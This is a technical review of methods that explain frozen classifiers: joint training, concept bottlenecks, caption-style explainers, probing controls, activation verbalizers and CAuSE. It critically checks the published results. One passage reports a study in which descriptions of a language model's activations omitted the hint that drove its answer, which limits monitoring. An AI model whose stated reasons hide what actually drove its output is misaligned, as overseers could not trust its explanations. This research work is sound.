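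An earlier study by the same group has the same gap but compares two joint designs. In *Teaching the Machine to Explain Itself using Domain Knowledge*, Balayan, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) trained 71 networks that compute the fraud decision from the predicted concepts and 71 that predict the decision and the concepts side by side. Of the 15 best fraud detectors, 14 used the first design. Some of the side-by-side networks predicted the concepts better, but they detected less fraud.

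Islam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, offer a fairer test. Their system, LEG, decides whether a prompt to a language model is unsafe and marks the words that make it so. Both tasks share one encoder and train together. The baseline uses the same encoder but learns only the safe or unsafe label. Islam and Surdeanu trained both systems on each of three datasets in turn and tested them on all three, with two encoder sizes, which gives 18 comparisons. LEG had the higher F1 in 14 of them. Averaging the differences shows where it gained and lost:

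| Encoder | Change in F1 on the dataset used for training | Change in F1 on the other two datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 86 million weights | −3.0 | +2.8 |
| 304 million weights | +1.6 | +2.8 |

All four losses occurred with the smaller encoder, whose score fell in all three tests on its own training dataset. One loss, from 76.6 to 68.7 on a set of real chatbot conversations, accounts for most of the −3.0. Islam and Surdeanu report that further tuning improves that result. A small network may lack the capacity to learn both tasks well. With the larger encoder, all nine differences were positive, although some were smaller than the variation between training runs.

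The gains may not come purely from learning to explain. GPT-4o-mini chose the words that LEG learned to mark, so unlike the baseline, LEG received information from a much larger model. LEG's loss also contains extra terms that put more weight on difficult examples, but these probably matter less. In one of the largest gains, LEG with the larger encoder raised F1 from 61.2 to 70.0 when trained on one dataset and tested on another, and a single run without the extra terms still reached 68.4.

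LEG also marked words better than methods applied to the finished baseline. When Islam and Surdeanu trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, the larger version of LEG reached a word-level F1 of 79.6, compared with 45.9 for the attribution method SHAP. A separate network trained only to mark words scored 69.5. Islam and Surdeanu did not train an explainer on the frozen baseline's activations, which would have been the most useful comparison for someone deciding whether to freeze the classifier. The word-level scores also measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini's choices, so they favour any system that learned from those choices.

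Explanations can improve a classifier even when they make little sense. In *Regularization Through Reasoning*, Shah, Cogill and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion weights to rate conversations for naturalness, completeness and staying on topic. One version learned only the ratings, and the other also learned written reasons for them. Larger language models had produced the ratings and the reasons. The version trained with reasons had lower test loss on the ratings for all three qualities on all six datasets. For naturalness, Shah and colleagues also trained one pair of models on each dataset and one pair on a mixture, then tested every pair on all six datasets and on 500 conversations rated by experts. The version with reasons did better in 45 of these 49 comparisons and worse in three.

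Shah and colleagues then replaced the reasons with words drawn at random from all the explanations. On the expert-rated conversations, the mean squared error for naturalness was 0.0175 with ratings alone, 0.0117 with real reasons and 0.0118 with the random words. On the other six test sets, the random words improved results about a third as much as the real reasons did. Words drawn from a dictionary helped less. They suggest that the extra text acts as regularisation, making the ratings harder to memorise. So whenever joint training raises accuracy, the classifier may have benefited from the explanation data without its predictions coming to depend on the reasons in it.

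These gains aren't available once the classifier is frozen. But an engineer who is still building the classifier can train it with explanations as an extra task, measure its accuracy, freeze it, and then train a separate explainer on it. That would preserve the accuracy gains from joint training and keep the final predictions stable.

### One model asked for both

A language model can classify an input and explain the label in a single response. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) showed four such models a few labelled pictures and asked them to classify another. The models had to give either the label alone or the label with one of four increasingly formal explanations, from an ordinary sentence to axioms in a formal logic. Average accuracy fell from 93.8% with the label alone to 90.1% with the axioms.

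Most of the drop comes from Qwen3 VL 8B, the smallest of the open models by total size, which fell from 95.1% to 83.0%. The average of the other three fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, and one of them did slightly better with the axioms. Asking for an ordinary sentence lowered the four models' accuracy by about 0.2 points on average. Despite its broader title, the study supports only the conclusion that some models classify less accurately when they also have to produce an unfamiliar formal notation.

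Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues didn't train any models, so their experiment provides no evidence about joint training, but it shows that predictions can change even when the weights are fixed. Asking for an explanation changes the model's input, and the explanation becomes part of the same output as the label. An engineer can avoid this by asking for the label first, storing it, and requesting the explanation in a second call. The explanation may still be poor, but it can't change the stored label.

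### A frozen backbone with a new prediction layer

Some systems freeze most of a classifier but replace the part that makes the prediction, so their predictions can differ from the original classifier's. Papers may still describe these systems as using a frozen network, since the backbone (the layers that compute the features) doesn't change.

IMPACTX is an example. Apicella and colleagues freeze the backbone $M$ of a trained classifier and add a second network that learns to reproduce attribution maps. A new prediction layer $C$ then reads the backbone's features together with a vector $z(x)$ from the second network. If $Q$ is the old final step, the predictions before and after are

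$$\hat{y}_{\text{old}} = Q(M(x)), \qquad \hat{y}_{\text{new}} = C(M(x), z(x))$$

Even with $M(x)$ fixed, the new system and the original classifier can assign different labels. The new system was more accurate in all nine combinations of three networks and three image datasets, by 0.2 to 4.7 percentage points. In the largest case, accuracy on 8,000 test images rose from 91.07% to 95.79%, so at least 378 images received a different label. There may have been more, because each image that went from right to wrong must be offset by another that went from wrong to right.

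Apicella and colleagues credit the improvement to the attribution maps, which direct the new layer towards relevant features. A simpler explanation is that the improvement may come from the added layers. The second network is nearly a full copy of the original classifier's architecture, so the new system has roughly twice as many layers computing features. These added layers also learn from the class labels, because $C$ reads the second network's vector $z$. Training the same enlarged system with the weight on the attribution loss set to zero would help separate the two explanations. Apicella and colleagues tried weights from 0.2 to 1.4 but do not report a run at zero.

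A post-hoc concept bottleneck also replaces the prediction layer. Its designer keeps the backbone, trains a component that turns the activations into concept scores, and then trains a new layer that predicts the label from those scores. The concepts now determine the prediction, which they can't do when an ordinary explainer is added to a frozen classifier. But they may leave out something that the old layer used. If the old classifier recognised grebes partly by the water around them and no concept score carries that information, some photographs will get a different label. Koh and colleagues trained a network to predict the bird attributes and then fitted a species predictor to its output. The error was 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for the standard network. This is only a rough guide to how much accuracy a post-hoc bottleneck could lose, because their network wasn't frozen.

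The result is a new classifier that needs its own tests, whether the accuracy rises or falls. A designer could run the old prediction layer alongside the new one and flag every input on which they disagree. Even when they agree, the concepts would explain only the new layer's prediction.

### An F1 score that rose from 70.5 to 93.9

The largest apparent gain from adding explanations, reported by Sarumi and colleagues, must have another cause, because neither of their explainers can change the classifier. Macro-F1 for predicting individual annotators' labels was 70.5 for an earlier classifier without an explainer, 92.3 with the prompt-only explainer and 93.9 with the bridge.

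The two explainers have different classification scores. F1 for one annotator was 87.9 with the prompt-only explainer and 94.3 with the bridge, while for another it was 96.7 and 92.5. If both explainers were attached to the same frozen classifier, with the same thresholds, their label predictions would be identical. Sarumi and colleagues may have trained the classifier again for each explainer, tuned the thresholds separately, or taken the labels from somewhere other than the classifier's output, but it's unclear from the paper which.

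The baseline isn't a like-for-like comparison either. The 70.5 comes from *NLP-ResTeam at LeWiDi-2025* (Sarumi, 2025), which tested five annotator-aware classifiers and found that the best one depended on the metric. That work was part of a shared task, a competition in which research groups work on the same data. The organisers had moved entirely to soft metrics, such as the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of labels (*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, 2025). A classifier prepared for those metrics may not have been set up to get a high F1.

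The newer classifier's training gives more weight to rare labels, which count as much as common ones in macro-F1, and uses macro-F1 on the development set to decide when to stop. If the older version lacked either feature, that could account for part of the difference.

The thresholds could account for more. Annotators could choose several labels for one item, so the classifier's output counts a label as chosen if its probability is above a threshold. In one published example, the probabilities were 0.25 for contradiction, 0.22 for entailment and 0.55 for neutral. A threshold of 0.5 gives only "neutral", while 0.2 gives all three labels. Sarumi and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 and kept those that best matched the annotators' choices on the development set. This is legitimate, but it can raise F1 without changing the probabilities, and they don't report whether the baseline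 was tuned the same way.

A more serious possibility is that the gold labels, which are the labels the annotators chose, reached the system during testing. The explainer's prompts contain these labels during training but not in use. If they were also present in testing, for instance because the prompts were prepared in the training format, that alone could explain very high scores. The paper describes no such leak, but its results are high enough to justify checking. After training on 388 items, the system with the bridge predicted an annotator's exact set of labels 92.4% of the time. The annotators accepted only 89% of their own explanations on a second look. The two percentages measure different things, but it would be surprising if a small model could predict people's judgements about as reliably as people stand by them.

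Chance probably doesn't explain the whole rise. The test set has 199 annotations, so the 1.6-point gap between the two explainers is about three annotations, while a gap of more than 20 points is dozens. Sarumi and colleagues could measure how much of the rise has to do with explanations in one more run, by testing the new classifier with the same thresholds and no explainer attached. If it scores about 93 on its own, the explainers added nothing to its accuracy. If it scores much lower, the reported labels can't have come from the frozen classifier alone.

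## Does the explainer describe the classifier or only the input?

A classifier's activations retain much of its input, so an explainer can learn to describe the input well without revealing anything about the decision. It might mention a grebe's red eye when the classifier relied on the water. To detect this, researchers have to compare the explainer with others that get less information from the classifier, or none.

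### Rewarding sentences that identify the species

Hendricks and colleagues wanted sentences that an ordinary captioner would not write. Their explainer reads the image feature and the predicted species, and learns from two signals. One is the usual loss on human sentences, $L_R$. For the other, the explainer writes a sentence $\tilde{w}$, and a sentence classifier that never receives the photograph guesses the species from the text alone. The reward is the probability it gives to the correct species $C$, so training minimises

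$$L_R - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[p(C \mid \tilde{w})\big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the reward. Choosing a word is a discrete step with no gradient, so they use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that makes each sampled sentence more likely in proportion to its reward. For a bronzed cowbird, "a black bird with a red eye" might earn 0.6 and "a black bird" only 0.02. The first would then count thirty times as much in the update.

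The reward worked as intended. The sentence classifier identified the correct species from 59% of the explainer's sentences, compared with 22% of a captioner's. That comparison favours the explainer, which was trained to satisfy that same classifier, so a separate measure ranked all 200 species by how similar their human-written sentences were to each generated sentence. The correct species ranked 13th on average for the explainer and 24th for the captioner.

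They also trained versions with parts left out. Two experienced bird watchers ranked the five versions' sentences for 91 photographs, with 1 as the best rank:

| What the explainer reads | Reward used | METEOR | CIDEr | Mean rank from bird watchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species label | no | 27.9 | 43.8 | 2.92 |
| Image feature | no | 27.7 | 42.0 | 3.11 |
| Both | no | 28.1 | 44.7 | 2.97 |
| Image feature | yes | 28.8 | 51.9 | 3.22 |
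| Both | yes | 29.2 | 56.7 | 2.78 |

The version in the first row generates the same sentence for every bird of a species. It has no access to the photograph or to any network's activations, yet it scored slightly higher than the version that receives only the image feature. So on this dataset, an explainer can match a captioner just by reproducing what people usually write about each species.

The reward depends only on the sentence and the correct species, not on how the bird classifier reached its prediction, so "red eye" earns the same reward for a grebe whether the classifier used the eye or the water. A test with wrong labels showed how strongly the label can shape the text. When Hendricks and colleagues gave the explainer a photograph of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", it wrote "this is a small bird with a red belly and a blue head", though the swallow has neither.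 *Grounding Visual Explanations* (2018) adds a critic, a network that checks whether each phrase describes something in the image. The critic could catch the blue head, but it would accept the grebe's red eye whatever the classifier had relied on.

### InterpNET's comparison

Barratt's captioner, which read only the image feature, scored 32.2 on METEOR. The explainer that read only the class probabilities scored 35.0, and the best explainer, which read every layer of a classifier with two hidden layers, scored 37.9. Barratt takes the improvement over captioning as substantial evidence that the activations represent the network's reasoning.

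The captioner is a poor stand-in for an explainer without a classifier, because its image feature comes from the second-to-last layer of a network already trained to recognise the same 200 species. Hendricks and colleagues report an accuracy of 84% for that network. Barratt's fully connected layers start from the same feature and reach at most 81.5%, so most of the work of recognising the bird happens before those layers. All the versions use a bird classifier's activations, so the comparison is between its earlier and later layers. An input-only baseline would need features from a network that had never trained on bird species.

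The reference sentences are a second problem. They all describe birds, so a higher score means only that the explainer is better at guessing what people wrote about a photograph. Knowing the species helps with that, and the probabilities provide the species in an easily readable form. They account for 2.8 of the 5.7 METEOR points that the best version gained over the captioner. The share is also about half on BLEU and CIDEr. Against the version with one hidden layer, which has the most accurate classifier, it is 2.8 of 3.9 points. (These shares are approximate, because each version has its own classifier.)

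Class probabilities are the classifier's output and contain none of its intermediate steps. Barratt suggests that the explainer given only the probabilities memorises the best explanation for each class. If so, this half of the gain comes from recalling typical sentences, much as the label-only version of Hendricks and colleagues' model does.

The other half is harder to attribute. The best version receives both the species and the image feature, so it can adjust a typical description to the individual bird. The hidden activations may also help, but Barratt did not test an explainer that received the image feature and the probabilities without them. If such an explainer also scored about 37.9, the hidden activations would have contributed nothing.

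The paper also overstates its advantage over earlier work. It says every version beat the explainer of Hendricks and colleagues on both METEOR and CIDEr, but two versions scored lower on CIDEr. Barratt's captioner scored 55.5 and the version with three hidden layers 54.3, compared with 56.7 for the older explainer. The METEOR scores are hard to compare too. Both papers trained a captioner of the same basic design on the same kind of image feature, yet Barratt's scored 32.2 and the earlier one 27.7. Some of the 8.7-point METEOR gap between the best InterpNET and the older explainer must therefore come from differences in the set-up. One difference may be the number of reference sentences. Barratt mentions ten per photograph and Hendricks and colleagues mention five, and a generated sentence has more chances to match one of ten.

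### Probes and control tasks

Language model researchers ran into the same difficulty with probes, which learn to predict one property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the probe can decode the property, but the network may never use it. Koh and colleagues point out that if a network predicts concepts alongside the label, editing a predicted concept doesn't change the label. Similarly, changing "red eye" to "red beak" in an explainer's sentence doesn't change a frozen classifier's prediction.

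It isn't even informative to ask whether activations contain information about the input. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, start from the fact that a network computes its activations $r(S)$ from a sentence $S$ by a fixed rule. Processing can lose information but can't create it, so for any property $T$ of the sentence, the mutual information $I$ (how much one quantity reveals about another) satisfies

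$$I(T; S) \geq I(T; r(S))$$

If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain with long vectors of real numbers, the activations contain exactly as much information about $T$ as the sentence does. The classifier can then only make that information easier or harder to extract.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced a way to measure how much of a probe's success could come from memorising. In the real task, part-of-speech tagging, "run" is a verb in "dogs run" and a noun in "a long run", so the probe needs information about the context. The control task instead assigns each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stays the same in every context, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective wherever it appears. Because the tags are random, the probe can succeed only by recognising each word from its vector and remembering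 its tag. The paper's measure, selectivity, is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

They tested probes that assign each word one of 45 tags, using vectors from ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its context. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The two look equally good on the real task, but the larger one could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer to 10 units lowered the control score to 80.6% but the real score only to 97.2%. Stopping training early barely changed selectivity on this task.

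Hewitt and Liang also tested a version of ELMo whose upper layers were replaced with layers that had random weights. A linear probe on the random layers still tagged 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Accuracy alone therefore hardly showed whether a layer had learned anything about language. Selectivity separated the two more clearly, at 20.6 for the random layers and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer.

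Pimentel and colleagues object that control tasks give every word a single tag, which removes the ambiguity that makes the real task interesting and lets a lookup table solve the control task without any learning. They also object that preferring selective probes means preferring probes that memorise badly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. They would always choose the most accurate probe, because it gives the closest estimate of how much information the activations hold. This is a good objection if the aim is to measure information, but it matters less for an explainer, where the worry is that it has memorised "red eye" for every grebe.

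*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the controls to a suspected shortcut. Its probes predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will recover the answer when inserted into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

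To test whether an explainer for a bird classifier describes individual photographs or only species, an engineer could shuffle the human-written sentences among photographs of the same species, train a second explainer on the shuffled pairs, and score both on the original test set. If the scores were about equal, the first explainer would have learned to describe only the species. If the first scored much higher, that would show it describes the individual bird, but not that the details it mentions affected the classifier.

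### Language models that describe activations

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026, first released in September 2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested two methods in which one language model, the verbalizer, answers questions about the activations of another, the target. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the verbalizer on questions and answers about activations from every word of the input. Patchscopes inserts the activation of a single word into a verbalizer that has had no such training.

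Earlier papers had evaluated LIT and Patchscopes on feature extraction, in which the target processes a text about, for example, the United States and the verbalizer has to name the currency. Li and colleagues used six such datasets, with 36 to 1,344 examples each: currencies of countries, countries of origin of foods, athletes' positions, athletes' sports, makers of products, and constellations of stars. The baseline was the same language model, given the text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B in both roles, LIT averaged 64%, Patchscopes 38% and the baseline 64%. With Ministral 8B, LIT averaged 61%, Patchscopes 27% and the baseline 68%.

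LIT beat the baseline on some datasets. On Llama, it was right about athletes' sports 84% of the time, compared with 76% for the baseline, and about their positions 66% of the time, compared with 59%. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the first 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and LIT had learned to answer briefly while the baseline tended to be wordy.

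Li and colleagues then checked whether the activations retained the input. They trained a language model on 8.8 million passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, to rebuild a passage from its activations in the target's 15th layer. The model reached a BLEU score of 95 out of 100 on the feature-extraction texts, which it hadn't trained on, when it had the activations for every word. With only one activation, the best score was 13. Those reconstructions kept the structure but lost details. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

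An ordinary Llama model then answered the questions using only the texts rebuilt from all the activations. It averaged 64%, the same as LIT and the baseline with the original texts. A verbalizer could therefore score this well by recovering the text and answering from its own general knowledge. The experiment doesn't prove that LIT works this way, but the benchmark can't rule it out.

To separate information in the target from information in the verbalizer, Li and colleagues trained the target on biographies of invented people. They then gave the target texts that contained a person's name but not the facts, and asked the verbalizer about that person. LIT named the right country 72% of the time when the attributes matched what the name suggests, but only 3% of the time when the attributes were shuffled among the people. When the attributes were made up, LIT got every question wrong, although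 the target had learned the facts.

In the reverse test, the verbalizer had learned facts about the made-up people and the target had not. The target's activations could not contain those facts, so a faithful verbalizer should score zero. LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible values, so a verbalizer that had learned the list would guess at least one in ten correctly. Whether LIT was guessing or repeating what it had learned, it presented its answers as a description of the target.

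Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) responded in *Activation Oracles* with a verbalizer trained on a wider range of tasks. They built their own version of the test with invented people and shuffled attributes, and gave the target only a name. Training raised the verbalizer's accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for the open models, and accuracy reached 35% with Claude Haiku 3.5. The verbalizer had never learned these facts and the input didn't contain them, so some of the information must have come from the target's activations. But the open models correctly answered over 80% of open-ended questions about the people when asked directly, so the verbalizer recovered only a small part of what they had learned.

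Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether descriptions of activations include the reason for a decision, rather than facts about people. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of language models, one that describes an activation in English and one that rebuilds the activation from the description. Denamganaï ran the model on multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, which showed whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this effect in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and language models that read them could recover little about its effect.

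### Tests for a new explainer

The simplest control is an input-only twin, a network with the same design and training data as the explainer that receives the input and the predicted label but no activations. The two should be compared on questions whose answers depend on the classifier, because the twin may score higher on similarity to human sentences without containing any information about the classifier. Suppose an engineer paints out the water in 1,000 photographs, and the classifier's label changes for 300 of them. A reader who always predicts "no change" is right 70% of the time. If the twin's explanations raise this to 75% and the explainer's raise it to 76%, the activations have added almost nothing. If the explainer's raise it to 90%, the activations have clearly helped. The comparison is fair only if both networks get the same training, because a frozen classifier's behaviour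 is a fixed function of the photograph, and a twin with enough examples could learn it too.

If an explainer receives both the input and the classifier's activations, swapping the activations tests whether it uses them or relies only on the input. For InterpNET, an engineer would keep the image feature of a grebe and replace the hidden activations and probabilities with those from a photograph of a gull. If the sentence stays the same, the explainer isn't using the classifier's activations. If it changes, the explainer may be responding only to the new label, as in the painted bunting example. A stricter test swaps activations between two photographs with the same predicted species, where blanking out regions has shown that the classifier relied on the beak in one and the water in the other. The explanation should then mention whichever of these the classifier relied on in the photograph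 that supplied the activations. Such mixtures never occur in training and may produce a garbled sentence, which doesn't count as a pass.

For the third test, the engineer replaces the classifier with one that has random weights and trains a new explainer on it. A new explainer is needed because the old one would fail on the unfamiliar numbers whatever it had learned before. For InterpNET, the network that produces the image feature would need random weights too. To pass, the explainer trained on the original classifier has to outperform the new one by more than the usual variation between training runs. Some methods that look convincing fail this kind of check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found that automatic scores for explanations of a model's features were often similar whether or not the model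 had been trained.

Attribution methods can be tested in a similar way without retraining anything. *FedXCrop* (2026) did this with a classifier of crop diseases, comparing heat maps before and after randomising its layers. When only the final classification layer was randomised, Grad-CAM maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals, and SmoothGrad maps had a correlation of 0.75. Much of a SmoothGrad map therefore reflected the image and not what the classifier had learned. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls such checks necessary but not sufficient. The same holds for explainers, because training the classifier on species labels makes the species easier to read from its activations, which improves the explainer's sentences even if they reveal nothing about the decision.

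The most demanding test uses two classifiers that disagree on the same input. Li and colleagues suggest a similar test for language models, using inputs that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently. For birds, the engineer could train one classifier on ordinary photographs and another on photographs with the background removed, then train an explainer on each with the same sentences. Suppose the first classifier labels a grebe on a beach as a gull because of the sand, and the second correctly labels it as a grebe. If both explainers mention a long white neck and a red eye, they are describing the photograph. If the first explainer mentions grey wings and a yellow bill, its text repeats what people write about gulls. The first explainer passes the test only if it mentions the sand.

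The engineer should also include photographs that the two classifiers label the same way for different reasons, because the label can't be used to tell the classifiers apart there. She also needs two explainers trained on the same classifier from different random starting weights, to see how much the starting weights alone change the sentences. An explainer trained on the existing bird sentences would almost certainly fail, because those sentences don't mention the background.

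## Can the explainer be trained to be faithful to the classifier?

If an explainer learns only from human sentences, its loss measures how well it predicts what people wrote, whether or not that describes the classifier. Training for faithfulness requires a loss that depends on the classifier's behaviour. There is no record of the classifier's true reasons to train on, so researchers use indirect signals, such as whether another network can recover the prediction from the explanation. *CAuSE* (Causal Abstraction under Simulated Explanations) has one of the most ambitious designs of this kind for explanations in sentences, and it presents a theorem that the explainer mirrors the classifier's causal structure.

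### A second route to the label

CAuSE explains classifiers that take an image and a text together, such as a detector of offensive memes. An encoder $E$ turns the input into a vector $c$, and a classification head $C_1$, a small network, turns $c$ into label probabilities. Both stay frozen. The explainer has four parts:

- The projection $\psi$ converts $c$ into a vector that a language model can read in place of its first word.
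- GPT-2, a small pretrained language model, writes the explanation.
- The aggregator $A$ adds up GPT-2's word scores over all positions in the sentence and converts the totals into a vector as long as $c$.
- The copied head $C_2$ has the same structure as $C_1$ and predicts a label from the aggregator's vector.

The classifier goes straight from $c$ to a label, while the explainer takes a detour through the language model:

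$$c \;\to\; \psi \;\to\; \text{GPT-2} \;\to\; A \;\to\; C_2 \;\to\; \text{label}$$

Training adjusts about 450 million weights in these four parts to minimise the sum of four losses:

$$L = L_{\text{text}} + L_{\text{imitation}} + L_{\text{swap}} + L_{\text{match}}$$

The text loss is the usual one on example explanations, which CAuSE's data filter limits to correct predictions. The weight-matching loss is the distance between the weights of $C_2$ and those of $C_1$. The imitation loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two heads' probabilities, which is zero when they agree and grows as they differ. In the paper's example, the classifier gives three labels the probabilities 0.10, 0.82 and 0.08, and the copied head gives them 0.20, 0.65 and 0.15. The divergence is

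$$0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.20} + 0.82\ln\tfrac{0.82}{0.65} + 0.08\ln\tfrac{0.08}{0.15} \approx -0.0693 + 0.1905 - 0.0503 = 0.0709$$

The paper prints 0.0307, which fits logarithms to base 10. Training software normally uses natural logarithms, which give 0.071.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Two networks can agree on every output and still compute it differently. For example, two tiny networks might each add three numbers. One stores the sum of the first two and then adds the third, while the other stores the sum of the last two and then adds the first. Their outputs always match, so a loss on outputs is the same for both. But if both run on (1, 2, 3) with the stored sum replaced by the one from (4, 4, 4), which is 8 in either network, the first returns 8 + 3 = 11 and the second returns 8 + 1 = 9.

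This kind of swap, called an interchange intervention, tests for causal abstraction, an idea that *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) credits to Geiger and colleagues. A simple model is a causal abstraction of a network if a mapping from the network's internal states to the model's variables respects interventions. This means that changing a state in the network and then applying the mapping gives the same result as applying the mapping first and then making the corresponding change in the model. In practice, researchers count how often the network's and the model's outputs agree after a swap. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, describes this count as a graded measure of faithfulness.

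CAuSE uses the test as a training loss. At each step it picks 20% of the neurons in the two heads at random, stores their activations for one input, and substitutes them while the heads process another input. The swap loss is the divergence between the two heads' resulting probabilities. In the paper's example these are 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20 for the classifier's head and 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31 for the copy, which gives a divergence of 0.083 using natural logarithms. The heads have 557,440 neurons, and according to the paper, 111 steps give a 99.999% probability of picking every neuron at least once. This coverage doesn't guarantee that the two heads end up responding alike.

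### The counterfactual score

The simplest score for CAuSE is the F1 for whether the explanation names the label the classifier gave, but this is a weak test. For three of the four classifiers in the experiments, an explainer trained only on the text loss scored at least 99 out of 100 on Hateful Memes. On the question-answering dataset VQA-X, the vision-language model LLaVA scored 88.1 without any training on the classifier or access to its activations, while CAuSE scored between 61.2 and 87.8. LLaVA could score well by simply answering the question, because the classifier usually gave the same answer, and input-only tests are meant to expose this problem.

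*CAuSE* therefore adds a harder score, Counterfactual Consistency via Multimodal Representation (CCMR), which takes four steps:

1. For each test input, find the most similar test input that the classifier labels differently.
2. Search for a change $\nu$ to the vector $c$ that makes the frozen head give that other label.
3. Pass $c + \nu$ to the explainer and see which label it names.
4. Compute the F1 score between the labels the explainer names and the classifier's new labels.

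If the change turns the classifier's verdict from "offensive" to "not offensive", the explanation should switch too. But the explainer has never trained on vectors like $c + \nu$, and many of its texts name no label at all. CCMR leaves these texts out, so the paper combines it with $G$, the percentage of texts that do name a label, in a harmonic mean:

$$\text{composite CCMR} = \frac{2 \times \text{CCMR} \times G}{\text{CCMR} + G}$$

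The experiments cover four classifiers. CLIP+MFB encodes the image and the text separately before combining them, while VisualBERT processes them together from the start. FLAVA is a newer model for images and text, and Qwen-VL is a vision-language model whose word-predicting layer the researchers replaced with a classification head. Recomputing the composites from their two components gives:

| Dataset | Classifier | Text loss only | Text and imitation losses | All four losses |
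|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful Memes | CLIP+MFB | 18.2 | 10.5 | **52.6** |
| | VisualBERT | 38.9 | 40.7 | **51.5** |
| | FLAVA | 4.4 | **45.2** | 25.1 |
| | Qwen-VL | 55.4 | 65.6 | **66.0** |
| e-SNLI-VE | CLIP+MFB | 29.0 | 41.3 | **76.2** |
| | VisualBERT | 59.2 | **68.9** | 63.8 |
| | FLAVA | 63.2 | 67.6 | **68.5** |
| | Qwen-VL | 77.9 | 69.6 | **80.8** |
| VQA-X | CLIP+MFB | 59.1 | 58.8 | **60.3** |
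| | VisualBERT | 11.4 | 9.9 | **40.2** |
| | FLAVA | 41.5 | 29.0 | **44.9** |
| | Qwen-VL | 18.3 | 8.3 | **28.7** |

One recomputed value differs a lot from the printed one. For CLIP+MFB on e-SNLI-VE with the text loss only, the paper gives 42.9, but the harmonic mean of its components, 79.9 and 17.7, is 29.0. Adding the imitation loss therefore makes the explainer better, not slightly worse as the printed value suggests.

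Training on all four losses gave the best composite in ten of the twelve cases. The clearest failure is FLAVA on Hateful Memes, where the explainer named a label in only 16.8% of its texts when trained with all four losses, compared to 64.0% when trained with the text and imitation losses.

The Hateful Memes results are poor evidence that the explanations follow the classifier. The largest gain was for CLIP+MFB, whose composite rose from 18.2 to 52.6. That rise came from the share of texts that named any label, which grew from 10.2% to 50.1%, while CCMR fell from 83.0 to 55.4. With all four losses, CCMR on this dataset was between 47.9 and 55.4 for all four classifiers. Guessing at random between the two labels would score about 50 if they were equally common.

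VQA-X gives better evidence because it has 3,129 possible answers, so random guessing would rarely succeed. On this dataset, CCMR rose from 6.2 to 26.8 for VisualBERT and from 10.4 to 18.4 for Qwen-VL. All of these results come from a single random seed.

Even a perfect CCMR would be little evidence that the stated reasons are faithful, since it checks only the label in the explanation and ignores everything after "because". It's also unclear where that label comes from. In the paper's description it comes from GPT-2's text, but in the pseudo-code it comes from the copied head, in which case the score wouldn't test the sentence at all.

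### The cost in plausibility

The extra losses made the explanations less similar to human ones. Averaged over the four classifiers, BLEU-4 (overlap with human explanations in runs of up to four words, scored from 0 to 1) fell from 0.51 to 0.48 on Hateful Memes, from 0.25 to 0.22 on e-SNLI-VE and from 0.30 to 0.11 on VQA-X. For FLAVA on VQA-X, it fell from 0.45 to 0.07.

The paper attributes this to a trade-off between faithfulness and plausibility. If a classifier's reasons differ from a person's, a faithful explanation has to differ from the human one and will score lower on overlap. In the paper's example, the question is "Is a storm going on?" and CAuSE's reason is "because it is black and white". The explainer trained only on the text loss wrote "the answer is in the sky above the clouds", which is closer to the human explanation. But the paper counts CAuSE's text as faithful and the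 other as unfaithful only because CAuSE's contains the classifier's answer. That test doesn't show whether the missing colour affected the classifier.

A low overlap score can also mean that the text is bad. For a picture of a juggler, CAuSE correctly reported that CLIP+MFB had predicted entailment, but then described a man running along a track and jumping over a hurdle. In another case, the classifier gave its predicted label a probability of only 0.52, and the explanation was incoherent but contained the word "Either". The paper interprets that word as a sign of the classifier's uncertainty, but it might just as well be a side effect of garbled text.

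Two annotators saw little difference overall between CAuSE's explanations and those of the text-only explainer. They rated 150 explanations of Qwen-VL's predictions from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent). For how well the text justified the prediction, CAuSE averaged 2.49 and the text-only explainer 2.29. For fluency, CAuSE averaged 2.79 and the text-only explainer 3.09. The annotators saw the input and the prediction, with no information about how the classifier had reached it, so they could judge whether a reason made sense but not whether the classifier had used it.

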